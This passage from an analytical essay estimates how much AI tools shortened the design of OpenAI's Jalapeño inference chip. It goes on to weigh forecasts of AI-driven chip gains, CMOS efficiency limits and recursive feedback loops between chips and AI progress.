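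The apparent saving depends heavily on the choice of start date. Compared with the usual 18 to 24 months, nine months is 50–63% shorter and 16 months is 11–33% shorter. Roach (2026), in *‘This is how AI should be used’*, reports that OpenAI cut typical development timelines in half, which fits only the nine-month figure. If the typical figure for a design "from scratch" includes work on the architecture, a fair comparison would use a figure between nine and 16 months.

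Despite its short schedule, Jalapeño did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt at peak throughput as NVIDIA's GB200 and GB300 systems in OpenAI's tests on three public language models. Shan and colleagues watched some of the tests in OpenAI's lab, although OpenAI supplied all the numbers. They consider NVIDIA's newer Rubin chip a fairer comparison, and Jalapeño also produced more output per megawatt than Rubin did in the early results available in July.

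### What OpenAI's models did

OpenAI started without a complete specification. The team simulated language-model workloads, changed the RTL, checked that it still worked, estimated its speed and area, and used the results to choose the next change. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) credits AI with exploring different implementations and shortening the cycles of design, measurement and verification. ServeTheHome reports that the team was still making major changes on the day it froze the RTL. Late changes are normally risky because engineers have to repeat much of the checking, so faster checks make late changes easier to accept.

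According to Shan and colleagues, OpenAI says that AI also shrank the arithmetic circuits. The area fell by 8% for the vector units, which apply one operation to many numbers at once, and by 10% for the matrix engine, which does most of the multiplication in a language model. The new circuits also had better timing and power than the initial ones, although OpenAI did not state the exact voltage, temperature and manufacturing conditions. ServeTheHome lists a 56% gain over a human baseline for a circuit that multiplies 16-bit numbers, but does not specify whether the gain is in area, power or speed.

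These percentages apply only to parts of the chip. If matrix engines filled 40% of the main die and vector units 10%, the two reductions would free 4.8% of the die (0.4 × 10% + 0.1 × 8%). Tom's Hardware estimates the die at about 840 mm², so they would free about 40 mm². The die is close to 858 mm², the largest that the factory's lithography machines can print. OpenAI says it used the improvements to fit more computing power into the chip on schedule, so at least part of the benefit was a better chip rather than an earlier one.

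Later models helped with the software. Shan and colleagues describe kernels of up to about 3,000 lines, written close to the level of machine instructions. People guided the early kernel work, but OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, later did more of it alone. For example, when the team decided to test DeepSeek R1, it had no kernel for that model's unusual form of attention, and Codex wrote one without help from OpenAI's kernel engineers.

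For selected parts of another model, GPT-OSS, AI-written code ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as code by human experts. The speedup for the whole model is smaller. For example, if those parts took 60% of the run time and ran 1.6 times as fast, the whole model would run about 1.29 times as fast. OpenAI also says the team brought three models that were not in its original plan to high performance within two months. This work came after tape-out, so it could not have shortened the nine months of design, but it did reduce the time needed to make the finished chip useful.

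### Other reasons for the speed

OpenAI's June announcement attributes the short schedule to close work between its hardware and software teams, its AI models, and Broadcom's expertise. Broadcom, which designs custom chips for several companies, handled the silicon implementation of Jalapeño and supplied networking technology. A third company, Celestica, worked on the boards and racks. Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026) reports that OpenAI did the core design and Broadcom contributed in connectivity and other areas.

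Broadcom reuses much of its logic from one customer's chip to the next, which can save time without any AI, and Tom's Hardware offers this as another explanation for the fast schedule. Shan and colleagues see the schedule as proof that AI accelerates chip design, but they also mention heavy spending, pragmatic decisions and a very good team. They add that starting from scratch may have helped, since OpenAI did not have to support older software.

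ServeTheHome reports that the Jalapeño team used XLS, which generates Verilog from higher-level code. Lahti and colleagues' comparison showed that higher-level code can shorten development even without language models, so XLS alone might also account for part of the time saved.

The only hint of how much time AI itself saved points to much less than the headline figure. Briefly's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI's tech found chip optimizations* reports that Brockman, OpenAI's president, said on a podcast that human designers would have needed weeks to find the optimisations the models found. He added that the models started from components people had already optimised. If AI saved one month in total, it shortened the time from first RTL to first use by 4%, from 23 months to 22. If it accounted for the whole difference between nine months and the usual 18 to 24, it would have shortened that time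 by 29–41%. Brockman was speaking only about optimisations, so faster verification could have saved more time.

The best way to narrow this range would be to compare Jalapeño with a similar chip that the same team designed without AI, but no company is likely to pay for one. Schedules for other large chips that Broadcom developed with customers, measured from first RTL, would at least show how much of Jalapeño's speed is normal for Broadcom. OpenAI's second-generation chip will be a less useful comparison, because the team will have more experience and can reuse parts of the first.

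### The 13 months after tape-out

OpenAI planned in August to begin deploying Jalapeño by the end of 2026, about 13 months after tape-out. Faster design tools do not directly shorten that period. The table shows what would have happened if the team had designed the chip twice as fast as it did, or instantly, with everything after tape-out unchanged:

| Period | Planned | Design twice as fast | Instant design |
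|---|---|---|---|
| First RTL to first deployment | 22 months | 17.5 (20% less) | 13 (41% less) |
| First hiring to first deployment | 29 months | 21 (28% less) | 13 (55% less) |
| First RTL to the end of 2027 | 34 months | 29.5 (13% less) | 25 (26% less) |

The second row is generous to AI because it includes the assumption that a company could also hire its team in half the time or no time at all. The third row matters most to a company that needs many chips. Shan and colleagues say production will increase gradually during 2027, with most of the output coming late in the year.

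OpenAI is in talks to install about 300 megawatts of Jalapeño chips in one data centre, according to The Information's *OpenAI in Talks to Put Its ‘Jalapeño’ AI Chips in SB Energy*. A pair of racks with 128 chips draws roughly 160 kilowatts, so 300 megawatts would power about 240,000 chips, not counting the electricity for cooling. Supplying that many chips depends on factories, memory makers and data-centre construction.

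NVIDIA took about ten months to get Rubin from tape-out to its first customers, compared with the 13 months OpenAI planned for Jalapeño. Rubin taped out in October 2025, a month before Jalapeño, and Rubin systems were starting to reach customers by late August 2026. NVIDIA has launched many chips and OpenAI had launched none, so a company with experience in production and testing can make up some of the time a newcomer saves in design.

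AI can also shorten part of the work done after the first chips reach the lab, which accounts for about seven of Jalapeño's 13 months. If AI halved those seven months by finding faults sooner and writing the software, the chip would arrive 3.5 months earlier, nearly as much as the 4.5 months saved by designing it twice as fast. But some of the work can't be rushed, because some failures may appear only after weeks of use. Shan and colleagues say that OpenAI is collecting reliability data with data-centre partners through January 2027.

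A design mistake can delay a chip by more time than AI saves. Jalapeño's first chips seem to have taken about six months to reach the lab after tape-out. If a team saved 4.5 months of design but missed a bug that required manufacturing the whole chip again, its chip would arrive later than one from a slower, more careful team. A repair that changes only the upper wiring layers would take less time. Because first versions are rarely good enough for production, AI that catches bugs before tape-out might save more time than AI that writes RTL.

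OpenAI has already sent a revised version of Jalapeño to the factory. It delivers roughly 25% more performance per watt than the first version, according to Shan and colleagues. The team kept testing the first version in the meantime, so the revision need not delay the project by its full manufacturing time.

### An earlier chip, a better one or more of them

A team that designs faster can use the time it saves to make design decisions later instead of releasing its chip earlier. OpenAI kept changing Jalapeño until the RTL freeze, which let it base the design on newer information about the models the chip would run. This helps with AI chips because language models can change a great deal in two years. A company could even keep its old release date and start the design nine months later, with a better idea of what customers will need.

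Circuit improvements don't show how a team used its time either. In November 2026, OpenAI described how its models had optimised circuits in Jalapeño and said it was applying the same approach to AMD's hardware. Such gains improve a chip but may take extra design time to find. Productivity figures, such as Synopsys's for its layout tuner, are just as ambiguous about how teams used their time.

Faster design could have its largest effect on how many chips a team produces. Suppose a team starts a new design as soon as the last one reaches tape-out, while other people handle manufacturing and testing. With Jalapeño's timing, each chip would take 22 months to arrive, but a new one would follow every nine months. Halving the design time would shorten the wait for each chip by 20% and double the team's output to one chip every 4.5 months. The company would have to pay for twice as many mask sets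 and write software for twice as many designs.

OpenAI is already overlapping its chip generations. In August, while still preparing Jalapeño for deployment, it said the second generation was "deep in development" and the third was taking shape. But if designs follow one another too quickly, the team cannot test one chip before it finishes designing the next. If each design takes nine months and manufacturing takes six, the first generation reaches the lab three months before the second one's tape-out, so engineers can still correct some mistakes. If each design takes 4.5 months, they would send the second generation to the factory six weeks before they could test the first.

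## How large could the total gain be, and would it speed up AI?

When Google published its placement method in 2021, one person discussing the paper online expected AI to make chips about 21% better value in total, while another thought quickly designed custom hardware could run new algorithms up to 1,000 times as fast. Most gains measured since then have been between a few percent and a few tens of percent, though one start-up reports threefold to fivefold gains for two designs it has not yet manufactured. Even a fivefold gain equals only about eight months of AI progress at the recent pace. Such a gain would matter more if better chips helped AI design still better ones.

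### Forecasts from 2021

The person who opened the discussion guessed that AI placement would raise the computation a dollar buys by 10% in the first year, 5% in the second and 2.5% in the third, as the easy improvements ran out. If the gain keeps halving, the total levels off:

1.10 × 1.05 × 1.025 × 1.0125 × … ≈ 1.21

The first three years provide a gain of 18%, and all later years raise the total to only 21%. The assumed gain is high for placement, where AlphaChip cut wire length by 3–6%, and about right for components such as Jalapeño's arithmetic units, which shrank by 8–10%.

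It may be far too low for a new architecture such as Frostbite, which reportedly improved performance per watt 4.59-fold. Architect Labs illustrates the interaction nets behind Frostbite with a program that places five queens on a small chessboard. The program takes 3,183 steps, but the longest chain of dependent steps is 262, so about 12 steps can run at once on average. An ordinary processor spends power working out which instructions are independent, while Frostbite gets that information from the program. Frostbite also keeps data in small local memories instead of large caches. The company shrank three of its test programs to 1/64 of their size in the original benchmark, so the advantage could be smaller on programs with more data.

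An engineer who had worked on physical design and verification expected better placement to add less than 1% to a chip's speed. The engineer saw more value in faster tools, because a layout run often took a week. Teams would use the saved time to improve the RTL, much as OpenAI later kept changing Jalapeño until the last day. The engineer also predicted that nobody would automate verification within ten years, and that automation would never cut chip design to a month.

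The one-month prediction already looks doubtful for small designs. In August 2026, Architect Labs announced Redwood, an AI accelerator that its system designed and verified in under two weeks from a specification written by two human architects. 华尔街见闻's *一颗完全由AI设计的芯片，全球首款！* reports that tests covered over 95% of the code and functions in every block, and that the team found no bugs when it moved the design from simulation to an FPGA. The system can rebuild and recheck the hardware within 48 hours of a change to the specification, except for whole-chip runs, which must wait for EDA tools. But Redwood has not been manufactured, and tests with high coverage can still miss serious bugs. The verification forecast runs until 2031, and people still do much of the checking on commercial chips.

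### Custom hardware for new algorithms

Another participant, who had worked with researchers on hardware design tools, thought the largest gains would come from designing chips for a new algorithm within days instead of years. This person expected speedups of 10 to 1,000 times for new algorithms and 2 to 50 times for existing ones.

One example was bubble sort, which repeatedly compares neighbouring numbers and swaps any that are in the wrong order. Sorting 1,000 numbers this way can take about 500,000 comparisons. A chip with a comparison circuit between every pair of neighbouring memory cells can make hundreds of comparisons at once and finish in about 1,000 steps, 500 times fewer. But estimates of the gain from custom hardware depend heavily on the software it is compared with. A good sorting program needs only about 10,000 comparisons, which reduces the chip's advantage to about ten times.

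For existing algorithms, the results so far are near the bottom of the 2021 range. Jalapeño did more work per watt than NVIDIA's systems, but less than twice as much. 华尔街见闻 reports that Redwood would deliver 1.75 times the throughput of NVIDIA's Jetson Orin Nano and use 1.9 times less power if Samsung made it in the same 8-nanometre process. That would be about 3.4 times the performance per watt, but the figure is projected from measurements on the FPGA.

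Much larger gains may require changing the algorithm too. Extropic's *Z1T* (2026) describes language-model-like networks redesigned for the company's probabilistic chips, with over 100 times the energy efficiency of GPUs. That figure comes from the company selling the chips, and conventional chips still do part of the work. The result suggests what unusual hardware might offer, but it is little evidence of how much AI adds to chip design. In Sequoia Capital's *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, Patel, who founded the research firm, also sees a possible 100-fold gain from designing models, software and chips together. This would come from a series of twofold gains, and reaching 100 would take nearly seven independent ones.

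### When specialisation runs out

A fourth participant replied that such gains would soon run out. Moving from general processors to GPUs and then TPUs had raised the share of transistors doing useful calculations, and that share cannot exceed 100%. This person thought the remaining gain was less than a factor of ten.

A rough calculation in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) supports this. NVIDIA's H100 has 80 billion transistors and performs about 540,000 16-bit operations per clock cycle, or one for every 148,000 transistors. If a third of the chip serves these operations, each one uses about 49,000 transistors. A simple 16-bit multiplier needs about 4,800, so the overhead is roughly tenfold. Designers cannot remove all of it, because the multipliers need control logic and data.

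Simpler arithmetic could provide further gains. A multiplier's size grows roughly with the square of the number of bits, and a 4-bit multiplier needs only about 300 transistors. But the AI model has to work well with such coarse numbers, which is one reason to design models and chips together.

### The physical limit

Ho and colleagues also estimated how efficient chips could become with CMOS, the transistor technology that nearly all processors use. Erasing one bit takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature, a limit set by Landauer's principle. A transistor needs at least ten times that energy, and possibly several hundred times, to switch reliably. The researchers assumed that one 4-bit operation switches between 30 and 3,000 transistors. The middle of these ranges gives about 1.9 × 10¹⁶ 4-bit operations per joule.

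Wires lower the limit. The energy needed to charge a wire depends on its length and the voltage, and its capacitance per centimetre has barely changed as chips have shrunk. Sending one bit across a modern chip takes about 600 femtojoules, four times as much as a 16-bit calculation. With wires and leakage included, the estimated limit is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule, about 200 times the efficiency of chips in 2023.

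Since 2000, efficiency has doubled about every 2.7 years. At that rate, chips would reach the limit around 2044. The estimate of the limit could be wrong by a factor of ten either way, which would move the date to about 2035 or 2053. Reversible computing, which recovers energy instead of turning it into heat, could go beyond this limit but would need very different circuits.

AI-designed layouts and architectures cannot deliver the whole factor of 200. Even if better design removed the H100's entire tenfold overhead, the remaining factor of 20 would have to come from better transistors, better wires or simpler arithmetic.

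### Design's share of past progress

Past gains are hard to divide between design and manufacturing, because many design ideas needed more transistors than older factories could fit on a chip. Manufacturing's share was certainly enormous. According to *Moore's Law, AI, and the pace of progress*, transistor density doubled every 2.5 years for 50 years, which comes to about a million-fold. (The essay gives a total of over 30 million, but that would require a doubling every two years.)

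Design has sometimes produced large gains in one step. The participant who favoured custom hardware said that Google's TPUs were 15 to 30 times better for machine learning than its earlier mix of processors and GPUs. Transistor density takes 10 to 12 years to grow that much. Hennessy (2026), in *Computational Challenges on the Road to AGI*, attributes the success of such specialised chips to doing more arithmetic per memory access and devoting less effort to control. But once a chip is specialised for a task, a designer cannot repeat most of that gain.

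Design may provide a larger share of future gains because progress in manufacturing is slowing. Hennessy notes that the time between manufacturing generations is increasing, and Asterisk's *Moore's law may be coming to an end* reports that progress has already stalled by some measures.

### Three feedback loops

If better chips lead to better AI, and better AI designs better chips, progress could feed on itself. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) distinguishes three such loops and gives rough estimates for each:

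| Loop | What AI improves | Main delay | Chance that progress accelerates | Possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Training methods, data and other code | About 3 months to train a model | 50% | 10¹² |
| Chip technology | Chip designs, manufacturing methods and equipment | Many months to adapt factories and make chips | 65% | 10⁶ |
| Chip production | The number of chips, using robots to build and run factories | Years to build factories | 80% | 10⁵ with energy captured on Earth |

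The chances apply once AI does all the work in a loop, and they don't account for obstacles such as regulation. Forethought expects the current kind of chip to contribute only about a factor of 100 to the millionfold gain in chip technology, which is close to the 200-fold estimate.

Chip design is one of the faster parts of the chip-technology loop. A factory can often start making a new design right away, while a new lithography machine must first be built and installed. Even so, OpenAI planned 13 months between Jalapeño's tape-out and its first use, long enough to train four new models one after another.

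Whether a loop accelerates depends on how quickly research gets harder. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) measures this with r, the number of times the technology doubles in quality when the total research effort so far doubles. If r is 2, doubling the effort makes chips four times as good, so they can run four times as much AI research. Doubling the total effort again requires twice as much work, so it takes half as long. If r is 0.5, the next doubling of effort takes about 1.4 times as long, and progress slows down.

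For computation per dollar, r has been about 5. Davidson and colleagues reduce this to 3 to exclude the contribution of equipment and other physical inputs, then double it to 6 because better chips also let developers train more capable models. They lower this to about 4 because easy improvements are running out. Physical limits may reduce r further, but Davidson and colleagues still expect it to be above 1.

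That figure covers the whole chip industry, including the companies that develop manufacturing processes and machines. If design accounted for a fifth of it, design's r would be 0.8, too low to sustain acceleration on its own. But Davidson and colleagues add the r values of loops that run at the same time. A software loop with an r of 0.9 would also slow down on its own, but the two loops together would have an r of 1.7 and could accelerate.

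### Ricursive Intelligence

Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini, who led AlphaChip, founded Ricursive Intelligence to build this loop. They want to cut chip design from years to weeks, according to Peddie's *AI firm uses AI to speed up chip design*. By January 2026 the company had raised $335 million at a valuation of $4 billion, with fewer than ten employees.

In *How Ricursive Intelligence's Founders are Using AI to Shape The Future*, an interview by Ricursive investor Sequoia Capital, Mirhoseini argues that AI methods now change faster than anyone can design chips for them. Faster design would let engineers develop a model and its chip together. The founders also say that AlphaChip's lead over human layouts grew with each TPU generation as the system trained on more blocks. This would amount to a scaling law for chip design, in which more training data leads to better chips, and those chips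 help train better AI. Ricursive plans to generate most of the data itself because it wants to keep customers' designs private.

The evidence for such a law is weak, because the TPU generations had different designs and a few data points cannot show how long a trend will last.

The cost argument is stronger. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ricursive Intelligence* puts the cost of designing a 3-nanometre chip at $600–650 million, of which 50–70% is labour. Eliminating that labour would save $300–455 million. Spread over a million chips, the saving is at most $455 each, which is small beside the price of a leading AI accelerator. Over 10,000 chips, it is at least $30,000 each. Cheaper design would therefore help most with chips made in small numbers, such as hardware for a new algorithm that few people use yet.

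Ricursive has not yet shown what its method can do for a chip. Its first release, in late 2026, was a language model, a variant of which runs the company's design platform. Ricursive Intelligence's *Introducing Ripple-65B Preview, a Frontier Open-Weight Model* reports that changes to the training recipe cut the computation needed for a given coding performance by a factor of up to 16 in small-scale tests. That is more than three times Frostbite's gain, and it required no new hardware. This result fits Forethought's expectation that AI will speed up software before chips.

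### Factories, memory and electricity

The person who made the 21% guess thought production, rather than design, limited the supply of chips. Designing a chip sooner does not add factory capacity, but a better design gets more computation from each wafer and each watt. If a data centre has a fixed power supply, chips that are 50% more efficient let it do 50% more work. Shortages of factory capacity and electricity therefore make chip quality more valuable, while limiting the benefit of a shorter design time.

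Memory is harder to work around. AI accelerators need stacks of fast memory, and making the processor's logic smaller does not reduce the data a model has to store. Hennessy points out that running many calculations in parallel can hide the delay in reading memory but cannot overcome a limit on bandwidth, the amount of data that memory can deliver each second. If a chip has to read 100 gigabytes of model data for each step of an answer, and its memory delivers 5 terabytes a second, each step takes at least 20 milliseconds, however fast the arithmetic is. The chip can serve many users with each read, but that does not shorten the wait for any one of them.

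Reading memory also takes a lot of energy. According to Ho and colleagues, fetching a 16-bit number from main memory uses about 500 times as much energy as calculating with it. A better adder saves little if the chip uses most of its power to move data. AI could help more by finding architectures that reuse data, though memory makers would still have to supply enough chips.

Any one-off improvement is also small compared with the recent pace of AI progress. Forethought cites an estimate that effective compute, which counts both hardware and better algorithms, has grown about tenfold a year. At that rate, a 21% improvement in chips equals about one month of progress, and Frostbite's 4.59-fold gain would equal about eight months if AI accelerators could match it. The full 200-fold gain that CMOS may still allow would equal about two years and four months of progress, but would take much longer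 than that to achieve unless AI also speeds up manufacturing research.
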